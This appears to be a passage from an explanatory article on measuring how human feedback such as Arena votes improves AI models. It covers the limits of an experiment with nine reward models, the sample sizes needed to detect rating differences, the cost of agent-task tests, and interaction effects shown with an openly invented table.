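The experiment shows the effect of choosing a different reward model, but it can't isolate the effect of any one source of human feedback, because the nine reward models also differed in size and design. Each was used to train only one version of the model. Training involves chance, so two runs with the same feedback can produce slightly different models, and more votes would only measure that difference more precisely. A developer would need to repeat the training several times to know how much of a small gain came from the feedback. Frick and colleagues also caution that the results might differ with another starting model or training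 method.

#### How many votes it takes

The number of votes needed depends on the size of the effect. A 10-point advantage means winning 51.4% of decisive votes, and it takes many votes to distinguish that from 50%. For a direct comparison of two versions, the number is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the better version's chance of winning. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

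| True difference | Better version's share of wins | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | about 38,000 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | about 400 |

If a third of battles end without a winner, detecting a 10-point difference between two versions would take about 14,200 battles. The September leader, Claude Fable 5, had 27,189 votes, but they were spread across many opponents. Comparing two versions takes votes on that pair, or many more votes against shared opponents.

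Agent sessions require similar sample sizes. If users approve about 60% of finished tasks, detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9,400 tasks with user verdicts per version, and more if the same people contribute many tasks. At the November price of $33.11 for a median coding task with Claude Fable 5.2, testing both versions would cost more than $600,000.

#### When two kinds of feedback work together

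Developers often combine sources, as Arena did when it trained image generators on both votes and explicit criteria. Separating their effects would take four versions of a model. The ratings below are invented.

| | Without the criteria | With the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Without votes | 1,100 | 1,110 |
| With votes | 1,120 | 1,150 |

Votes alone add 20 points and the criteria alone add 10, but together they add 50. The extra 20 points come from combining them, perhaps because the criteria keep the model from learning undesirable behavior from the votes. Removing the votes from the full version would lower the score by 40 points, and removing the criteria would lower it by 30. A developer who ran only those two tests and added the results would put the total improvement at 70 points instead of 50.

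Outsiders usually can't run such tests because only the developer has the versions. Arena's private testing would suit these tests well, but the results would be credible only if the developer said in advance which versions it was comparing and published all their scores.
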